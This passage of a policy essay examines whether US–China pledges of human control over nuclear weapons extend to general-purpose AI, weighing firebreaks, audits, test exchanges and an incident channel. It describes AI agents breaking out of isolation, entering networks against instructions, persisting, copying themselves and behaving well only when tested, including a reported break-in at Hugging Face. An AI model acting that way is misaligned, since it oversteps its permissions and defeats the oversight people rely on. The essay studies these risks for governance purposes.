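
The nuclear pledges fit the third premise worst, because it covers systems that act outside their instructions. The pledges limit what a state hands over to a machine, whereas loss of control involves a machine taking control it was not given or continuing to act after people have told it to stop.

The American rule of October 2024 forbids agencies to use AI to remove a human from the loop. This resembles a promise not to give control away, which a government could keep even if an AI system seized control. The Lima sentence affirms the need "to maintain human control," which is closer to a promise to protect that control, and a government could break it through carelessness. If an AI system broke into the launch chain and took the launch decision from a leader, the state would have failed to maintain human control, although nobody had delegated anything.

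The statements of 2026 differ in the same way. China's phrase "kept under human control" would cover a system that escaped its developer, while Bessent's phrase "should not be allowed to be autonomous" would not, because it is about what people permit and an escape happens without permission.

These promises also take different amounts of work to keep. A state can keep a promise not to delegate by doing nothing. To stop AI systems from taking control, developers have to monitor them, limit their access and be able to shut them down. Even careful developers can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face against their instructions.

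States have dealt before with the difference between handing something over and having it stolen. Under Article I of the NPT, the five recognized nuclear powers may not transfer nuclear weapons, or "control over such weapons," to anyone. That article did not settle what states owed each other if someone stole nuclear material, and they negotiated a separate treaty for that. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, requires its parties to guard material in international transport and to make stealing it a crime. The parallel is loose, because the convention covers civilian material and not weapons, but it suggests that governments don't regard a ban on handing something over as a duty to prevent its theft.

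Some people fear that humans could gradually lose control to AI without any transfer or theft. On November 22, 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI, as VOA reported. Nobody would have to order such a handover. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that if nobody defines which decisions must stay with humans, military commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Each might sensibly choose to trust the software on a particular day, but after a few years of such choices humans could have very little control left. A pledge that humans decide would still be literally true, because a commander would have approved every order.

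### Holding a government to its reasons

Public statements sometimes constrain the governments that make them. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig studied one case in "The Community Trap" (2001). Several members of the European Union had little to gain from admitting the poorer democracies of Central and Eastern Europe. But they had spent decades describing European integration as open to all European democracies, and supporters of enlargement shamed them into consenting by reminding them of this.

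This worked because the members belonged to a community with shared values and cared about their standing in it. The United States and China have much less of a shared community. The nuclear powers have also resisted attempts to hold them to the principle they accepted, human control of nuclear weapons. None of them voted for Mexico's resolution at the United Nations in 2025.

The bigger obstacle is that few nuclear states would gain much by automating a launch. A government will keep a decision in human hands only if it values human control more than what it gives up, so a nuclear pledge shows only that it places some value on human control. The pledge doesn't show whether the government would keep humans in charge of general-purpose AI if that meant giving up much more.

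With general-purpose AI, *c* can be large. Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value," according to Frudd. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead" in the race. He evidently thought the agreement would not set the United States back in that race.

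Private ownership also makes restraint harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, each owns its arsenal, and a president who opposes automatic launch can order the armed forces not to build an automatic launch system. Private companies develop most frontier AI in both the United States and China, so a government can't keep a promise of human control over that AI without regulating those companies.

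The difference in cost is easy to overstate, however. Companies that sell AI don't profit from losing control of it. A developer whose model escapes loses a valuable asset and may face lawsuits, so it has its own reasons to keep control. But it bears only part of the damage, and time spent on safety may let a competitor get ahead. Without regulation, it will probably spend less on control than would be best for everyone. Many governments regulate civilian nuclear power for a similar reason, including where private companies own the plants.

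So the argument should be most persuasive where the cost of consistency is low and the subject is close to nuclear weapons.

### An agent in a nuclear network

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can find security flaws. The agent finds a password and uses it to enter a contractor's server. From there, without being told to, it reaches a network that carries status reports from Chinese early-warning radars. It changes a setting to keep its access, which delays the reports by ten minutes, and nobody at the company knows what it has done.

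The United States has not broken the Lima pledge, because Xi still decides whether China uses nuclear weapons. It has not clearly broken the 2022 formula either, because the three Western governments were presumably making a promise about their own decisions. The formula would apply if the agent had instead reached an American radar network and the delay was critical to what the President learned. The pledges do not address the original case, which is more likely to cause an international crisis.

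The November agreement doesn't settle the case either. No one in Washington allowed the agent to take a military action, but the United States and China could disagree about whether it took one. A Chinese officer who finds an intruder in a warning network may reasonably suspect that someone is preparing an attack. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned that major powers, given their mistrust of one another, could easily misinterpret AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation.

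Still, the argument from the pledges is strongest here. If the United States wants humans to control what its own President learns in a crisis, because errors there could start a war, it can hardly dismiss errors by an American agent in a Chinese warning system, which carry the same danger of accidental war. Restraint would also have a fairly low commercial cost, since no company makes money by sending test agents into radar networks. A government could accept a rule for this case without accepting any general principle about AI.

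However, a rule that no AI system may enter nuclear networks would not stop an agent that can't detect that it is entering one. The contractor's server isn't labeled as a route to early-warning radars. To make the boundary clear, a government would have to tell developers, and perhaps its rivals, which networks to avoid, and that list would also show attackers what to target.

### Letting AI build its successor

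Suppose instead that a company's directors let their best AI system choose the training data for the next model, write the training code and design the tests the new model must pass. Staff read a weekly summary and approve the release.

This delegation has the same form as the kind the pledges forbid. Humans knowingly let a machine make decisions with very large consequences, partly because a rival might move faster. Advocates of an American "dead hand" cited speed too. An unnoticed flaw could also pass from one model to the next, especially if the system that writes the tests shares it.

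The reasons behind the nuclear pledges only partly carry over to AI development. If the AI system makes fewer mistakes than the researchers, the worry about mistakes becomes a reason to delegate more to it. Accountability is a stronger reason for human control, because the directors will answer for the new model, and if nobody on the staff understands how it was developed, they will be answering for something they couldn't have judged. The concern for the authority of national leaders hardly applies, at least until the new model could threaten a state.

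It is also hard to say which decision in AI development must stay human. A nuclear launch has an identifiable moment when someone gives the order, but building a model involves thousands of choices, none of which hands over control by itself. Bessent's proposal to share methods for testing models before release would create such a moment, because someone has to decide whether the model passes. But if the AI system wrote the tests, that person may be in the same position as a president who knows only what the warning software shows.

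Restraint is also a serious competitive disadvantage, because if AI can speed up AI research, the companies and countries that let it do so will gain most in the race that Bessent says the United States must win. Some American politicians do want to stop. VOA quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who responded to Wang's essay by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But there is no sign that she or anyone else in the debate thinks the nuclear pledges already require a pause.

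### Where the wording of 2026 came from

If the leaders' 2026 statements came from the Lima pledge, they would be good evidence for the extension argument, because governments would already be extending the pledge. But Lonergan's word "echoes" describes only a resemblance, and the statements and the pledge could both have come from an older statement.

China was calling for human control of AI well before Lima. Its "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence," which an expert committee advising the government published in September 2021, say that people should be able to halt an AI system at any time and that AI should always remain under human control. In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks those who research and develop AI to "ensure that AI always remains under human control." Xi's public remark at the White House in September 2026 was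 nearly identical. The Chinese Foreign Ministry had quoted him to the same effect in August, linking the point to that year's worries about AI safety and to reports that some models could attack critical infrastructure, not to nuclear weapons.

China's sentence therefore almost certainly did not come from the nuclear pledge. The pledge may instead have drawn on China's position on AI. China had wanted human control of all AI since 2023, so it could accept human control of nuclear decisions in 2024 as a special case. This may be part of why Xi agreed to the pledge after the refusal at Seoul.

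Researchers at Fudan University trace the official US-China dialogue on AI to Biden and Xi's meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, a year before the two leaders' nuclear pledge in Lima. That same month, at a British summit on AI safety, both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent." That language is much closer to the problem of misaligned systems than anything in the nuclear pledges. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, cites the declaration alongside statements about AI risk by Chinese officials and scientists.

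The talks seem to have resumed in 2026 because of concern about frontier models. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the US and China would discuss the risks of their increasingly powerful frontier models. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, links the need for talks to "the growing number of incidents involving frontier AI systems." The incident channel owes something to the Cold War hotline, but not to the nuclear pledges. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people had likened it to the "red telephone."

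Bessent's November statement is the best candidate for a commitment carried over from the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. Both are short rules, agreed between an American president and Xi, about who must take part in a decision to use force, and the November statement widens the subject to major military action. It also resembles China's 2025 promise about weapons systems and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, so its link to Lima is uncertain. Neither government has said that it was building on Lima.

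In the White House's account of the Lima meeting, the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons comes between one about the need to address the risks of AI systems and one about developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner." Both governments had general-purpose AI in mind and could have said that humans must control it, but they said so only about nuclear weapons.

This history makes the argument for extending nuclear commitments to general-purpose AI unnecessary for China and difficult for the United States. China has directly accepted the general principle of human control over AI, whatever it means by that, so nobody has to derive it from a nuclear pledge. The United States has accepted the nuclear principle many times, but by early December 2026 it had not accepted the general one in a joint text. The argument would therefore have to persuade Washington, which under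 Trump has said it will reject any global mechanism to control AI.

### A first step or a false comfort

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called human control of nuclear decisions a "good place to start." On this view, the pledge is useful even if it implies nothing about general-purpose AI. Agreeing on an easy sentence shows two rivals that they can agree, helps their officials get to know each other, and gives them a phrase to build on. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites the Lima declaration as an example of what a dialogue can produce short of formal commitments. The paper recommends that the two sides regularly share how they identify and reduce specific risks, without negotiating.

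The record after Lima is mixed. The governments had held one official dialogue on AI, in May 2024, six months before the pledge. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes it as "setting up the table," with no major agreements. Xiao complains that the two leading AI powers went more than two years after that dialogue without holding a second. A change of president explains some of the delay, but a useful first step should have made the next one easier, and there is little sign that it did. Supporters can reply that the November 2026 agreement, if Bessent described it correctly, covers more ground than Lima, and that an administration hostile to its predecessor's AI policy continued in the same direction.

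The opposite worry is that such a sentence makes people feel safer than they are, and the press coverage in November gives this some support. Bessent said that humans should be "involved" in military decisions, but the headlines in A News and TechRadar put humans "in charge," and the Czech headline said that an algorithm must not decide on life and death. Readers of those headlines would expect much more than a human who glances at a screen and clicks "approve," even though that human is "involved."

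Officials can also use a pledge as an excuse, as France came close to doing when it repeated its commitment and voted against a text that asked for details. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that, in the new dialogue, an endorsement from the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize follow-up. Liao, who favors limits on military AI, told VOA that AI mistakes would keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider." He also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how such errors could start or escalate a war.

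In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, and so did public alarm. The American and Soviet programs moved underground, and each country conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. But the treaty also helped prepare the way for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later and for a 1996 ban on all nuclear tests, which has never entered into force.

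The test ban stopped something that the three governments were doing and wanted to continue, whereas the human-control pledges stopped nothing that anyone has identified. The pledges are weaker in this respect and make a poorer first step, because the two governments that made them got no practice in giving something up. They also create somewhat less false comfort. In 1963 people stopped worrying about fallout that could be measured in milk and children's teeth, but few people were worried about an AI launching missiles before the governments promised to prevent it. The false comfort becomes more dangerous if people apply the promise to general-purpose AI, where neither government has yet said what it would do.

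## What would turn the principle into an obligation

The Partial Test Ban Treaty named specific acts, and each party could detect the others' breaches from its own territory because a nuclear explosion in the air leaves debris that drifts across borders. The treaty left out underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections to verify a ban on them. The human-control pledges name no act that a rival could detect from its own territory. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons, but have made no formal commitment to renounce one.

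A pledge becomes an obligation when it specifies what a state must do and others can tell whether the state has done it. Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, who took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua track-two dialogue, proposed additions of this kind in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). Kimball proposed others on behalf of the Arms Control Association in a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Most of these proposals concern nuclear forces, and some would do much more than others against a misaligned general-purpose system.

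### A common definition of human control

Jiang wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a joint definition of "meaningful human control," which the expert dialogue's parallel glossaries did not provide. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) also recommended clarifying what counts as "appropriate," a word in the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment."

The two governments have done something similar before. In 2015 the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT published a joint glossary of nuclear terms, with China leading the work. Experts from the same five countries met from 2022 to 2024 to discuss nuclear risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which grew out of those meetings, recommends adding AI to the glossary.

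A useful definition would include agreed answers to particular cases, such as whether humans keep control if software alone chooses which warnings reach the leader. A rival can check that a state has adopted the definition by reading it, but can't check that the state's command system follows it. The definition would mainly help after something had gone wrong, when both sides would know whether to call it a breach.

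A definition of human control that covers only who decides on nuclear use would do little about an AI agent that acts without having been given any decision to make. The definition would help more if it also included the ability to stop a system, as the Chinese experts' entry on controllability already does.

### A ban on cyberattacks that no human ordered

Sisson's rule would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would explicitly ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and would also protect energy, finance and health care. According to The Straits Times, neither government had publicly endorsed these ideas as of September. To comply, a state would have to write the rule into its cyber forces' orders and build a human approval step into their software.

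Sisson's rule, taken alone, doesn't forbid an attack that a human orders. A government whose software turns up in its rival's warning network could therefore show that it had kept the rule only by admitting that a human ordered the attack, which is the more hostile act. The Future of Life Institute's framework avoids this problem by ruling out all cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, whoever or whatever starts them, so the victim doesn't need to know who gave the order.

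A complete ban is harder to accept, though. States spy on each other's command systems partly to see whether an attack is coming, and spying inside a network looks much like preparing an attack. Kimball also warns that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. An attacker who meant to disrupt only conventional forces could then break the ban by mistake.

An AI agent that enters a warning network on its own does what these rules are meant to prevent. But a rule about what states may permit doesn't cover an agent that acts without permission, so each state would also have to answer for agents run from its territory. International law has a weak version of such a duty. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory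 to violate another state's rights. The knowledge requirement is a problem because even a developer may not know what its agents have done. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until nine days after the break-in. A duty that depends on knowledge also gives a government some reason not to look, so a serious rule would require states to make their developers monitor their agents.

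### Firebreaks

Kimball wants automated firebreaks in command systems that would block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a human approved it. In his main example, the AI systems that assist with early warning have no physical connection to launch authority. He would also keep AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans, or choosing new ones once a nuclear war had begun.

Suppose the warning software shows its assessment on a screen, and nothing in the room connects to the equipment that sends launch orders. An officer who believes the assessment has to pick up a telephone to act on it. Even if the software is faulty, hacked or misaligned, it can't launch anything. This protection doesn't depend on testing the software, which matters because tests reveal little about rare failures and adversarial inputs.

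Physical gaps and automatic blocks on escalation both have weaknesses. An officer who relays an AI system's false warning by telephone passes on the error, which is why the Future of Life Institute's framework also calls for a separate source of information to compare with any AI system that assesses threats. Malware can also cross a physical gap. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, reached computers with no internet connection, probably on USB drives. "Escalation" is also hard to define for an automatic block. Launching a missile clearly counts, but dispersing bombers could be a threat or a precaution.

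An inspector could in principle confirm that a cable is missing, but no state is likely to let a rival's inspectors trace the wiring in its command bunkers. Firebreaks are still the proposal that carries over best to frontier AI, because they work whatever the system's aims are. A laboratory can create one by running an agent with no outside connection, though it works only as long as the separation holds. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet but found a way out.

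### Reports, audits and an appeal from Rome

In a September article, Kimball proposed that military officials from nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations and on what they have done to reduce the risks. In a July speech, he said the reports would go to a standing group of government experts, who would also discuss further limits. The idea builds on General Assembly resolution 80/23, which no nuclear-armed state supported.

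Nobody could verify such reports directly, but a detailed report is riskier to falsify than a one-line pledge. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to his command's mission, because they help it analyze large amounts of data. A report would have to list the tasks that AI performs. Chinese analysts could then compare the list with budget documents, contracts and whatever their spies had found, and any contradiction would suggest that the report was false or incomplete.

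Kimball also wants independent audits. The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which is outside the armed forces, publishes unflattering findings about the Pentagon's AI projects. China's military auditors answer to the Central Military Commission, which commands the forces they audit. Beijing would therefore learn more from audits than Washington would, so American officials could reasonably object. In its framework, the Future of Life Institute asks only for regular inspections at the national level, which are easier to accept but less informative.

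Auditors can ask questions about any AI system, such as what it has access to, who can shut it down and whether its monitoring software is running. An auditor who asked these questions might have noticed that OpenAI was not running its own monitoring software on the tests that led to the July break-in. But Kimball's audits would cover armed forces, so the companies that build frontier models would need a separate rule.

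Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts also issued an appeal from Rome in July. In Kimball's summary, they urged governments to act now, with help from frontier AI developers, researchers and other countries, to avoid the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. That is too general for a rival to identify any particular act as a breach. The appeal does usefully add a role for developers, whom the nuclear pledges leave out. Developers know best how their models fail, but they don't always know what their models are doing. For example, on July 14 OpenAI had not yet discovered that the intruders Hugging Face had shut out the day before were its own agents. Kimball spoke that day on a panel with Jason Pruet of OpenAI, at an assembly of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome.

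### Exchanging tests

The exchange of testing practice that Bessent expects would require a state to share methods, such as how long its testers let an agent run and how they look for cheating. The state wouldn't have to share results or hold back a model that failed.

Some results could be checked anyway. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so American testers can download those models and run the tests themselves. American companies mostly keep their models on their own computers and sell access to them, so outsiders can test how the models behave but can't inspect their workings. Neither arrangement lets outsiders test a model that a company uses internally and hasn't released.

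Of all the proposals, this one deals most directly with misaligned systems. Like any testing, it is limited because a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. Sharing tests creates further problems, because developers who know a test can train a model to pass it, and a good test of hacking ability also shows people how to hack. The Future of Life Institute's framework goes further for nuclear command, with shared testing protocols and agreed performance standards. That would be closer to an obligation, but the states would have to agree on a passing score.

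### What is public about the incident channel

The US–China incident channel is the only one of these ideas that the two governments have adopted. American and Chinese officials met in New York before the September summit, where, according to Stan, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent's explanation that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency". The summit approved the channel without defining what counts as an incident.

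On November 10 Bessent described it as a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. According to EconoTimes, he thinks either side should be able to send a prompt warning when its own models are involved. A week later, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

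That puts the duty to notify others on the country whose company built the model, which may be the last to know. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in four days before OpenAI realized who was responsible. The country that finds an intruder should have to give notice too. Washington and Moscow accepted such a rule in the 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which requires each to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. China is not a party to the agreement.

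The 1971 wording also suggests how to define an incident. It relies on something a duty officer can see, whereas a definition based on "misalignment" or "loss of control" would depend on a cause that nobody knows in the first few hours. China and the United States could agree that an incident is any unexplained activity by an AI system in certain kinds of network, such as nuclear warning or a power grid. They would have to treat these incidents as one subject, because an agent in a nuclear warning network involves both loss of control and nuclear command. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua lists loss of control over AI agents among the non-military topics for the dialogue, separate from the red lines on nuclear command.

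Reports would also have to reach the channel quickly. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life, but even 24 hours is far too long for a nuclear alert. The governments also organize responsibility for AI differently. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department, along with nuclear weapons. The United States divides the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, and the Treasury secretary has been its main public voice on the channel.

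### Why a government would admit an incident

Admitting an incident embarrasses a government and shows rivals where its companies are weak. If it stays silent, it risks being taken for an attacker. Let *E* be the cost of admission, *A* the cost of being taken for an attacker, and *p* the probability that the other side finds the agent and traces it. Ignoring everything else, a government gains by speaking up when

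*p* × *A* > *E*.

If an agent is in a warning network, *A* could include war, so even a small *p* should be enough to justify disclosure. If it has only copied a foreign company's customer records, *A* is modest and silence will often look better.

The Soviet Union's conduct after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 shows how much depends on *p*. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days after the reactor exploded, and spoke only after instruments in Sweden detected the radiation. Five months later, governments opened for signature a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Good monitoring by potential victims therefore supports an incident channel, because a government is more likely to admit what others will discover anyway.

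### An agent nobody sent

The case of the American agent in a Chinese radar network could also happen in reverse. American technicians find an AI agent changing settings in a network that carries data from early-warning satellites. They trace its traffic to computers rented by a company in Shanghai. The company had told the agent to look for flaws in a supplier's software, and nobody at the company or in the Chinese government knows where it has gone.

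An American officer who calls Beijing may reach nobody with the authority to talk. During the balloon incident of February 2023, Chinese officials refused their American counterparts' calls on the existing military hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins, quoted in The Straits Times, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer." A new channel would have the same problem unless Beijing authorized junior officials in advance to answer it.

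If somebody does answer, the honest reply is "we don't know yet." Jiang's plan for a military AI hotline would let governments tell each other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. That may be enough to stop the Americans from treating the intrusion as deliberate in the first hour.

By morning Beijing says it was an accident. A government that had ordered the intrusion would probably say the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Americans think there is a 50 percent chance Beijing ordered it. Suppose also that Beijing would call it an accident 95 percent of the time if it was one and 90 percent of the time if it wasn't. The statement would then lower the Americans' estimate only to about 49 percent.

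Now suppose Beijing also has the agent stopped within the hour and hands over a list of every machine it entered and every password it took, which matches what the American technicians find. An attacker would lose the access it had worked for, so it might do this 10 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a government facing a real accident. The estimate falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125,

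or 12.5 percent. An incident channel would therefore be worth much more if the two sides agreed in advance on what to do after an alert as well as what to say. The 1971 agreement contains a rough precedent, because a state whose nuclear weapon is involved in an accident must try to render it harmless.

The case is harder if the agent has copied itself to computers in other countries and the company can't stop it. That would be close to loss of control in the strict sense. Beijing could then help most by admitting that it can't stop the agent and explaining how to recognize it, though this would also be the most humiliating thing it could say. But both governments would want the agent gone, and the Americans would have little reason to punish the admission.

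In the first few hours, a shared definition or a ban on AI cyberattacks would make little difference. American leaders would depend on their other sources of warning, such as ground radars, to learn that no missiles were coming.

### What a rival could check

An intercontinental missile is large, takes years to develop and often sits in a silo that satellites can photograph, whereas a model can be copied in minutes, changed by an overnight update and run on the same computers as a payroll system. Even if inspectors examined one version of a state's warning software, they couldn't be sure that the same version was running the next day. The Future of Life Institute's framework describes transparency about such algorithms as something to pursue "in a distant future."

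Secrecy makes a binding pledge even harder to verify. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that an agreement needs enough openness to catch cheating but not so much that it exposes a state to attack, and that for many weapons no level of openness meets both conditions. Nuclear command is an extreme case, because a tour that convinced Chinese visitors that a human approves every American launch would probably also show them which command links to attack.

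Even a visitor who watched an officer at a console couldn't tell whether his refusal would stop anything, or whether he had any evidence apart from what the software gave him. In an interview described in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, the political scientist Sheena Greitens asked the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz how meaningful the pledges are when it is "really hard to verify any use of AI in nuclear command and control." Rivals have to rely on indirect evidence, such as published rules, contracts, exercises, intelligence and accounts from insiders, such as one of Perimeter's officers.

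Perry World House thinks people often overstate such obstacles. It argued in November 2026 that how fast armed forces adopt AI matters more for reducing risk than how fast AI advances. It considers adoption slow enough that an agreement reached now would cover systems that keep changing for years rather than months. It also sees AI's commercial origins as an advantage, because the standards and testing practices for civilian AI are already partly public and governments can cite them in an agreement more easily than classified programs.

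Fujimoto and Benz borrow Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's complaint that AI moves too fast for negotiators. The argument about absorption is a good reply to it. The argument is especially persuasive for launch equipment, since the American system for sending orders to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. It is less persuasive for data analysis, where the American commander already calls AI integral. It doesn't apply to the companies that build frontier AI, which use their newest models before any army does. Most of the agents in the July break-in ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

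Public testing standards give two armed forces a common measure, but a rival still can't tell whether a classified system has met it. Outsiders can often test a commercial model themselves. Perry World House's optimism is therefore justified for nuclear systems, because they change slowly, and for public models, because outsiders can often test them. Neither advantage would help much with a secret military system built on a fast-changing commercial model.

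### What works without enforcement

Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the incident channel would not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between them or include any enforcement. She prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals' conduct easier to understand without limiting their arsenals.

The theory starts from the fact that harmless and hostile acts can look alike. A large exercise near a border may be training or the start of an invasion, so a nervous neighbor prepares for the worst. If both sides would rather avoid a war, both gain from information that distinguishes the two cases, so neither needs to be forced to provide it. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. This made announced exercises less alarming and unannounced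 ones more so.

The same could happen with AI. If Washington and Beijing made a habit of reporting minor incidents, silence about a serious one would raise suspicion. A single alert in a crisis, after years without any, would carry much less weight.

Such measures don't stop a government that means harm. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document, which grew out of the Helsinki arrangements, to ask Russia to explain the troops near its border. Russia didn't answer, and nobody could compel it to. The silence was informative, but Russia invaded less than two weeks later.

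They don't act on a misaligned system either, since they change only what governments believe about each other. They could prevent an escaped agent from starting a war, which is a large benefit, but someone would still have to find the agent and shut it down.

Enforcement would have to come mostly from each country's own laws. Kimball considers changeable national policies and executive orders inadequate, and wants legislation as well as international agreements. A law that required developers to monitor their agents and report intrusions within an hour would bind companies whether or not the other country passed one. It would also produce reports that could be shared through the incident channel.

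| Proposal | What it adds to the pledge | Can a rival check it? | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definition of human control | Agreed answers about which cases count as a breach | The text, yes; the practice, no | Slight, unless it includes the power to stop a system |
| Only humans may start AI cyberattacks on nuclear command | Covers attacks on the rival's systems as well as one's own launch decision | Hardly, because an intrusion doesn't reveal who ordered it | Some, if states must also monitor agents run from their territory |
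| No cyberattacks on nuclear command at all | The same, without the question of who gave the order | Partly, when the victim can trace the intrusion | The same |
| Firebreaks | A physical barrier between AI and launch | In principle, but no state is likely to allow the inspection | Strong for whatever lies behind the barrier, none elsewhere |
| Regular reports | Details that later evidence can contradict | Partly, against contracts and intelligence | Slight, unless companies report too |
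| Independent audits | Someone outside the chain of command looks | Only where auditors are independent and publish | Good, if auditors also visit AI developers |
| Rome appeal | A role for AI developers | No, since it names no particular act | Slight |
| Exchange of testing practice | Covers general-purpose models before release | Often for public models, not for secret ones | Good, but weaker if models recognize tests |
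| Incident channel | A way to explain what neither side intended | Each side can see whether the other answers | Limits the consequences after an escape, but doesn't prevent one |
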